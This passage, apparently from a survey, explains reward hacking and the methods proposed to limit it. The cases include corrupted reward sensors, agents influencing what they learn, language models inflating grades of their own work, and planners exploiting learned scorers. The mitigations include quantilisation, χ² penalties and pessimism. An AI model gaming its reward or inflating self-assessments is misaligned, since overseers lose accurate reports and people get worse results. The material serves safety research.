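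- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the process is unbiased. But when they disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by asking the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unbiased. They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable by using the reward function the agent would have learned under a fixed, harmless policy. The agent then has to predict what people would have said in a situation that never happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the agent may still have an incentive to gather information by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user.

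### Corrupted reward channels

An agent can also fail without influencing what it learns, if its evidence about reward is faulty. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this by adding a corruption function C to an ordinary decision problem. In state s, the agent observes

```
r̂(s) = C( s, r(s) )
```

instead of the true reward r(s). In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

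If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half the worst possible regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore make the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

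They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it. They prove that, even when at most two states are corrupt, both agents have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step for some sets of possible environments, where n is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

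Trying to maximise the true reward doesn't help, because the agent can't tell which readings are false. A high reading in the shower could mean that the shower is the best place or that the shower has broken the sensor. If the agent thinks the first is more likely, it stays in the shower. If it distrusts perfect scores and prefers readings of 0.9, it is vulnerable to a fault that produces 0.9. Either way, the agent settles in one state, and it does worst if that state is corrupt and its true reward is 0.

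The margin argument would give a limit on the damage if observed and true rewards never differed by more than some small ε. Everitt and colleagues considered and rejected this assumption, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of 0, as in all their examples.

A better remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. Suppose there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. From both states, the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be right. An agent that could observe only the reward of the state it is in would still have three possibilities for the two values: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

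Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The paper proves that the regret per step of the agent seeking true reward falls to zero in the long run if the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, most of which must then be correct. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. But this doesn't work if the person makes the same mistake wherever the robot asks.

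Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents on a grid with several goal squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, a standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. Agents that chose at random among high-scoring squares, a method called quantilisation, averaged true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77.

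### Checking each update against present values

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of planning with the present function into a training method. The method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values and checks whether the agent would endorse the result under its present values.

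The agent first learns from data with no examples of cheating. Later, whenever an observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It simulates both policies and scores them with the current reward model and value function. The method discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

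If these scores are always within ε of the true return, the margin argument guarantees that an accepted experience leads to a policy at most 2ε worse than the policy without it, and that the method never rejects an experience that would improve the policy by more than 2ε.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 runs each. In one task, a robot arm was supposed to reach a target, but it received a bonus of 50 if it stayed in one small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learning agents exploited such bonuses. In all seven tasks, the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

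Much of this success may come from the initial data. When the researchers froze the reward model after the first stage and accepted every later experience, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check made a clear difference in a task where the agent saw a penalty for crossing a punishment square only when a supervisor was present. Without the check, 9 of 10 runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. Without any initial training, the full method did no better than an ordinary agent.

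One grid world contained a version of the delusion box, a bucket that made every tomato look watered. The method avoided it only because the researchers supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. In most other tests, the method also simulated the policies with the environment's true dynamics. A learned world model worked too in the one grid world where the researchers tried it.

The check can also reject accurate corrections. Suppose the delivery robot expects a reward of 11 for leaving a parcel in the lobby but receives 3. Learning from this would make it use the lift instead, which its present function scores at 10. Because 10 is less than 11, the method would discard the experience and the robot would keep using the lobby. The guarantee allows this because ε is 8 here. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated starting evaluator can entrench bad preferences,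 and that the method won't reject a form of cheating that the reward model already scores highly.

### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own work can influence its reward without changing any code. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, the model's reward was an external score of its answer. In the second, the model also graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

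The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. For summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

When Llama's reward on the summary task was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. When the reward was the external score, that score was about 0.20. Llama's grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on average when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so rewarding the grade accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The rest may be overconfidence, though ROUGE, the external score, can also give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference.

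Inflation was smaller on the film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the better choice when it always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most some r below 1. A single honest step loses at least 1 − r in reward, even if the best possible behaviour follows. The models didn't need to calculate this in advance, because training reinforced whatever earned reward, and high grades earned reward regardless of the answer.

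Removing the grade from the reward takes away this direct incentive. But Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it recognised that they affected human trust, its deployment or the choice of future training data.

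## How can a distortion be kept from steering the planner?

Designers can remove a language model's grade of its own work from the reward, but a planner usually has no other score to replace a distorted one. They can still limit how far the planner follows the distorted score. Most methods keep the planner close to behaviour that people already trust, such as that of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour.

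### How much harm a given amount of search can do

Bakshi and Bose work out the most that a distortion can cost a planner that selects among N proposals. A planner that ignored the scores would give every proposal the same weight. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i as a multiple of that equal share, so that the w's average 1. The distance that the planner has moved from its proposals is then:

```
s = √( average of (wᵢ − 1)² )
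```

If the planner divides its weight equally among the k best of N proposed plans, s is √(N/k − 1). With 256 proposals, s is 1 when the planner uses the best half and about 16 when it uses only the single best plan.

The predicted gain from searching is the weighted average of the predicted returns minus their plain average. The true gain is the same calculation with true returns. The two differ only because of the errors, eᵢ:

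```
predicted gain − true gain  =  average of (wᵢ − 1) eᵢ
                            =  average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)
                            ≤  s σ
```

Here ē is the average error and σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals. The second line holds because the terms wᵢ − 1 average zero, so subtracting a constant from every error doesn't change the result. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average product of two lists is at most the product of their root-mean-square values. The two sides are equal when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight it gets.

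The delivery robot is an example of this worst case. Its errors for the lift, the ramp and the lobby are 0, 0 and 8, so σ is 3.77. Always choosing the same one of the three plans is a distance of 1.41 from picking at random, so the gap between predicted and true gain can be at most 5.33. Choosing the lobby has a predicted gain of 1.33 over picking at random and a true gain of −4, so the gap equals that maximum.

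### When to stop searching

If the designers know σ, or an upper limit on it, the planner can guarantee a true gain of at least the predicted gain minus σs. Bakshi and Bose prove that weights of the following form make this guarantee as large as possible:

```
wᵢ = max( 0, (Ĵᵢ − c) / λ )
```

A plan that scores below the cut-off c gets no weight, and every other plan gets weight in proportion to how far its score exceeds c. The temperature λ sets the search strength, and c is the value that makes the weights w average 1. These are called χ² weights because s² is usually called the chi-squared divergence.

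Lowering λ makes the planner search harder. At any λ, the product λs is the rate at which the predicted gain rises with further distance. Each unit of distance also lowers the guarantee by σ, so the planner should stop when λs has fallen to σ. (Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping training early compares the same kind of rate with a threshold.)

If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weights guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search. When the designers measure true return in the scorer's units, this condition holds exactly when predicted and true returns are not positively correlated across the proposals.

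Suppose the planner has 256 proposals, the scores are roughly normal with a spread of 1, and the errors have a spread of 0.5. Its options include:

| Selection | Distance s | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weight on the best 64 plans | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| χ² weights at the stopping point | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Equal weight on the best 26 plans | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
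| The single best plan | 16 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

In the worst case for the last row, the scorer is nearly right about 255 plans and overrates the chosen plan by about 8. Adding proposals makes this guarantee worse, because with N proposals the top score grows only like √(2 log N) while the possible error grows like √N. With 10,000 proposals, the guarantee is about −46.

Such a concentrated error may be rare. If the errors were normal and independent of true return, the single best plan would gain about 2.1 in true return on average, and the χ² weights only about 1.0. The stopping rule therefore gives up half of the likely gain to avoid a possible large loss. Bakshi and Bose tested this trade-off at 2,042 states from their robot simulations. When given the true error spread, the rule didn't lose at any state, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations of return, depending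 on the setting. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0. A planner that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

The guarantee covers only the robot's choice among proposals. Averaging the proposals can also do harm, since the average of a plan that passes left of a pillar and one that passes right may lead into the pillar. On most tasks, averaging lowered return by at most 0.05 standard deviations. The robot also loses return because its proposals are noisy and it looks only 20 steps ahead, and the stopping rule prevents neither loss.

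### Harder search on simulated robots

Bakshi and Bose then measured how much true return robots lose when they search against a learned scorer. Two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, use walking robots, and in the others a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. The scorers for the walking robots were trained on the crowd workers' labels described earlier. For the arm, most labels came from a program whose labels matched the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs, and the rest came from Bakshi and Bose, who labelled clips without knowing which was better.

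The next table shows the average true return for the imitation policy alone, for gentle search (temperature 3) and for hard search (temperature 0.01). The last column shows the average true return for hard search using the true reward instead of the learned scorer.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
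| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward, so the scorer caused the drop. The cause is less clear on Hopper, because harder search also lowered the return with the true reward. The robot usually fell over later in the episode, beyond what a 20-step plan covers.

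The drawer task with human labels was the worst case. The person's choices agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided, and the scorer trained on those choices predicted 97% of the ones held back for testing, more than any other scorer. But at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. On its own, the imitation policy opened it in all 10 runs. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

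The cause seems to be the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 pairs and ranked the rest correctly, it never opened the drawer. When they left out 55 random pairs instead, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs again. A planner that chooses among small variations of one plan needs similar plans to be ranked correctly, and people find those pairs hardest to judge.

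On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task, where the return was 948 with 2,000 synthetic labels, but not on the plate task, where it was only 319.

The losses also occur when a learned world model replaces the simulator, and when the scorer judges camera images instead of states. On the drawer task, harder search with the learned model lowered the return from 842 to 650. The image scorer predicted held-out labels about as well as the original scorer, yet hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Best-of-N selection had the same problem. Using a verifier trained on 500 pairs to choose among 16 noisy actions gave worse results than taking a single noisy action.

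### Testing the scorer where the planner will use it

Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it was not measured on the plans the planner proposed. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was instead much higher across the proposals (0.66) than per step on the labelled data (0.08).

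Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule therefore uses the earlier check on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. Let c be the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way as the ranking. If predicted and true returns are jointly normal, their correlation is:

```
ρ = sin( π (c − ½) )
```

The planner then sets σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of its scores and follows the stopping rule. If the scorer agrees on 75% of pairs, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 71% of the spread, so the planner searches moderately. At 60% agreement, σ is 95% of the spread and the planner barely searches, and at 50% or less it doesn't search at all.

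This is how the rule compared with other fixes on the same tasks. The first three fixes keep the temperature at 0.01, the next two adjust it, and the last uses a different search method.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
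| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| χ² weights, mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Mean of five scorers minus their spread | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Optimistic planner | 423 | 195 | 260 | 129 | 68 |

The calibrated rule was the only fix that kept the arm working in every run. With the human-label scorer, the rule turned search off for every calibration set. But the imitation policy alone did better than the calibrated rule in four of the five columns, so on those tasks the rule mainly limited the damage from planning with a poor scorer.

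χ² weights alone helped little, and the reason shows up when Bakshi and Bose plot return against the distance moved, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. Within each task, the results lie near a single curve that rises or falls at first and then bends downwards, as Gao and colleagues found for language models. At equal distance, exponential and χ² weights gave similar returns. The choice of weights thus seems to matter less in practice than how far the planner moves.

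The calibrated results in the table rely on rankings by true return. When the person whose labels had trained the human-label scorer ranked the 100 pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left mainly the easy pairs and made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for the ties also raised the first person's result to 10 of 10.

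Better labels helped more than any rule for using poor ones. For the drawer, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 pairs, let the planner use it, and used the other 250 labels on clips of what the planner then did. With the same total of 500 labels, this raised hard search's return from 504 to 834. Also subtracting the spread of five scorers raised it to 975, above the imitation policy's 898. This method takes more work than labelling old recordings, because someone has to run a planner that may be exploiting its scorer and judge the results, though running it is harmless in a simulator.

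All of this evidence comes from simulated robots with small scorers. The human labels came from two people on two tasks, and most results average 10 runs. *Goodhart in the Planner* is a preprint. Bakshi and Bose used a language model to help with the derivations and experiment code, though they reviewed the work themselves. The lemma takes three lines to check, so the experiments most need repeating.

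### Lowering scores where models disagree

The designers can also penalise plans whose scores are uncertain. They train several scorers, called an ensemble, on the same labels from different random starting points. They then lower each plan's average score, and lower it further the more the scorers disagree. Lowering scores for uncertainty is called pessimism, and is the opposite of the bonuses that encourage exploration.

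Suppose five scorers rate the lobby at 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 and all rate the lift at 10. The lobby has the higher average, 11, but its ratings have a standard deviation of 5.7. Subtracting this as a penalty lowers the lobby's score to 5.3, below the lift's 10, so the robot takes the lift. If all five scorers had learned that a parcel beside any door is a success, they would all rate the lobby 11, the penalty would be zero and the robot would leave the parcel in the lobby.

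Both outcomes occurred in Bakshi and Bose's tests. On the drawer with synthetic labels, hard search took the arm into a part of the workspace that the training data did not cover. The scorers disagreed there, and the penalty raised the return from 504 to 801. With human labels, the penalty raised the return only from 216 to 261. Across their settings, disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share errors. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to score each plan by the number of scorers.

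The optimistic planner in the last row of the table adds the disagreement to the score, as a planner might to collect informative labels. It was the strongest planner with the true reward but the worst on all three arm tasks with a learned scorer. It failed mainly because it was better at finding high scores, not because of its optimism. It still failed when Bakshi and Bose removed the disagreement bonus.

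### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilisation is a simpler way to limit search. The agent ranks options from a trusted source by score, keeps a top fraction, such as the best 10%, and picks one of those at random. With a 10% cutoff, no option becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was in the source. If one proposal in a million would cause a disaster, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it with each choice, however high the scorer rates that proposal. An agent that always picked the highest-scoring option might cause the disaster every time.

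Everitt and colleagues, in their work on corrupted reward signals, take the idea from Taylor (2016) and prove a guarantee for a version with a fixed threshold. Their agent explores every state, picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most q of n states are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of states have a true reward above δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. With the best threshold, the agent's long-run loss per step is at most:

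```
1 − ( 1 − √(q/n) )²        at   δ = 1 − √(q/n)
```

For example, with one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968. About 32 states have a true reward above that, so the agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. If it picks any other state, it earns at least 0.968 per step. Its expected loss is therefore at most about 0.06 per step, whereas an agent that always chose the highest observed reward could lose nearly 1.

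Other ways of adding randomness don't give the same protection as quantilising. Everitt and colleagues describe a state where one action keeps the agent in place, for a reward just below 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will usually end up in the corrupt state, because more actions lead there. A quantiliser that picks randomly between the two states has an even chance of avoiding it. In their grid experiment, an agent that was more likely to pick actions with higher estimated value averaged a true reward of 0.11, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for the quantilisers.

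Individual quantilisers still differed widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 in true reward, because each agent chose one square and stayed there, even if its true reward was low. The guarantee also depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. If only one state in 1,000 is good and ten are corrupt but look just as good, the quantiliser picks a corrupt one 10 times out of 11.

### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism at inference time

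Best-of-N selection in language models involves the same trade-off between missing good options and trusting bad scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off for a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the base model's responses is ε.

Their limit on the loss from best-of-N has two main parts. The part for missing good responses shrinks as 1/N, and the part for choosing overrated ones grows as ε√N. The best N balances the two, which makes the limit proportional to ε^(2/3). They prove that in some problems no choice of N can do better than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

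Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives responses the same χ² weights as Bakshi and Bose's rule. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes N responses, and the method uses their scores to find the cut-off below which a response gets no weight.
2. The model writes more responses, and the method accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. The method returns the first response it accepts, or one further response if it accepts none.

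With the right penalty, the loss is at most proportional to ε. If designers improved the reward model enough to cut ε to a thousandth of its value, the upper bound on the loss would also fall to about a thousandth, compared with a hundredth under best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The loss also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the good responses the method is meant to find.

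In best-of-N, N determines both the amount of computation and the degree of caution. This method controls caution with a separate penalty, so the number of responses mainly determines the amount of computation. Generating more responses can still lower the result, but not below the guarantee. The method needs roughly 1/ε responses, compared with about ε^(−2/3) for best-of-N. For an error ε of 0.01, that is 100 responses instead of 22, before constants and logarithms. The ideal penalty also depends on ε and the coverage, which designers may not know.

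Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N became less accurate on school mathematics problems from GSM8K once N was large, while their method did not. Their method transfers imperfectly to robots. It draws one plan according to the weights, and Bakshi and Bose found that this gave lower returns on HalfCheetah and the drawer task than averaging the proposals.

A χ² penalty can also be large for a change that a KL penalty barely penalises. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, raising the probability of one-in-a-billion outputs to 1% gave a KL divergence of only about 0.15. The χ² divergence is about 100,000, because it squares the factor by which each output becomes more likely.

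### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Whether a penalty of this kind is enough depends on how good the proxy was to begin with. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a usable proxy as one whose reward correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving.

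A strong correlation between scores and true returns under the base policy doesn't prevent hacking. Suppose the delivery robot's base policy takes the lift on 60% of trips, takes the ramp on 39.9% and leaves the parcel in the lobby on 0.1%. The robot's faulty scores for these options are 10, 8 and 11, and the true returns are 10, 8 and 3. The correlation under the base policy is 0.97, but a robot that optimises the scores leaves every parcel in the lobby, and its average return falls from about 9.2 to 3.

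The lemma about distance shows why. If we measure the proxy and the true return each in units of its own spread under the base policy, and r is their correlation, then:

```
true gain  ≥  r · (proxy gain)  −  √(1 − r²) · s
```

Always taking the lift has a distance of 0.8 from the base policy and a guaranteed true gain of 0.6. Always choosing the lobby has a larger proxy gain, but its distance is 32 because the base policy almost never goes there. Its guaranteed true gain is −6.2, almost exactly its actual result. A robot that subtracted the penalty from its score would take the lift. For a policy that acts over many steps, s compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

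This definition fits the planner's situation better than Skalse and colleagues' stricter one, because it considers only the policy that optimisation produces. But whether a proxy counts as hacked depends on the base policy. If the base policy chose among the three plans at random, for an average return of 7, a proxy that led the robot to the ramp would not count as hacked, although the ramp is worth 2 less than the lift. A strong penalty also prevents the planner from finding much better policies that differ greatly from the base policy.

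### Planning with less foresight

An older line of work makes the planner plan less well to keep it from exploiting errors in its world model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares planning in a learned model to fitting a curve to a few data points. A flexible planner finds policies that do well only because of the model's errors, just as a flexible curve fits the noise in the data.

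They prove a version of the margin argument for a planner that chooses only from a restricted set of policies:

```
regret  ≤  (best return overall − best return in the set)
           + 2 · (largest error in the set)
```

Shrinking the set of options can't lower the first term or raise the second, so the best size is between very small and very large. For example, taking the lobby out of the delivery robot's options removes the robot's only error without any loss.

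One way to shrink the set is to plan with a lower discount factor, an idea Arumugam and colleagues take from Jiang and colleagues (2015). They repeated the earlier experiment on random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Planning with an intermediate discount factor lost the least true return, and the best discount factor rose as the planner got more data. Planning as if some later actions would be random worked in much the same way.

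Another approach is to limit the size of the policy. In a simulated moon landing, a planner used a learned model of the simulator to train neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept improving in the model, but beyond about 250 units they landed worse in the simulator itself.

With lower foresight, the robot may ignore a distant office, because a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 82% at 0.99. The theoretical limit on the loss is also too loose to guide the choice of discount factor. For the random problems, the limit is lowest with no foresight when there are fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition, but in the experiments some foresight already worked better with a few dozen trajectories. The safe horizon derived from Lobel and Parr's limit has a similar purpose, and like these restrictions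 it mainly addresses errors in the world model. A reward model that overrates the next state will mislead a short-sighted planner too.

### Should an agent look for highly rated plans at all?

These methods start with a planner that looks for high scores and then restrain it. Some alignment researchers think this design is a mistake. They argue that an agent built to find the highest-rated plan has the rating as its goal, and it can get a high rating either by delivering parcels or by fooling the evaluator. The designers then have to build an evaluator that can't be fooled by any plan the agent can think of, so the planner works against the evaluator.

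They would prefer an agent whose goal is the deliveries themselves and which uses evaluations only to compare the plans it happens to consider. Suppose two robots discover that the lobby gets a high score only because their evaluators respond to nearby doors. A robot whose goal is to make deliveries would discount the score, while one whose goal is high ratings would head for the lobby because it has learned that this produces them. The delivery robot can still make mistakes, but it has no reason to look for errors in its evaluator, and it can avoid situations where it expects to misjudge.

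The same researchers argue that such an agent would still work acceptably with imperfect goals. For example, a robot that cares slightly too much about speed still delivers parcels. But a search for the highest-rated of all possible plans can fail because of one overrated plan.

Critics reply that designers would still have to give the robot its goal, probably by training it with feedback. If a trainer mistakes a photograph of a delivered parcel for a delivery and rewards it, the robot may come to want photographs and pursue them as competently as the other robot pursues ratings. The mistake would then be in the robot's goal instead of in the evaluator. Defenders answer that a rating-seeking design has an additional fault, because even a robot that perfectly pursued the ratings of a good evaluator would be pursuing the wrong thing. But two small faults may do less harm than one large one,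 so the additional fault doesn't show that the rating-seeking design is less safe.

Considering only a few plans doesn't make a robot safe either. If training has taught its plan generator to produce plans that the evaluator rates highly, much of the search has already happened before the robot compares its proposals. Critics add that an evaluator only has to withstand the search that its particular agent can carry out, so it need not be perfect. It would be more likely to withstand that search if it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. The defenders doubt that anyone could secure an evaluator against an agent of similar intelligence.

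The robot experiments bear on part of this dispute. Bakshi and Bose's planner has no representation of its scorer and no desire for high ratings, yet searching harder was enough to stop it from opening the drawer. Wanting the right thing would therefore not protect an agent that compares enough plans using a faulty estimate. The results support the advice to search gently and stay near familiar plans, at least until someone has tested the scorer on unfamiliar ones. They can't show whether an agent that understood its own evaluator would avoid the evaluator's errors or seek them out, and neither side offers an experiment that does.
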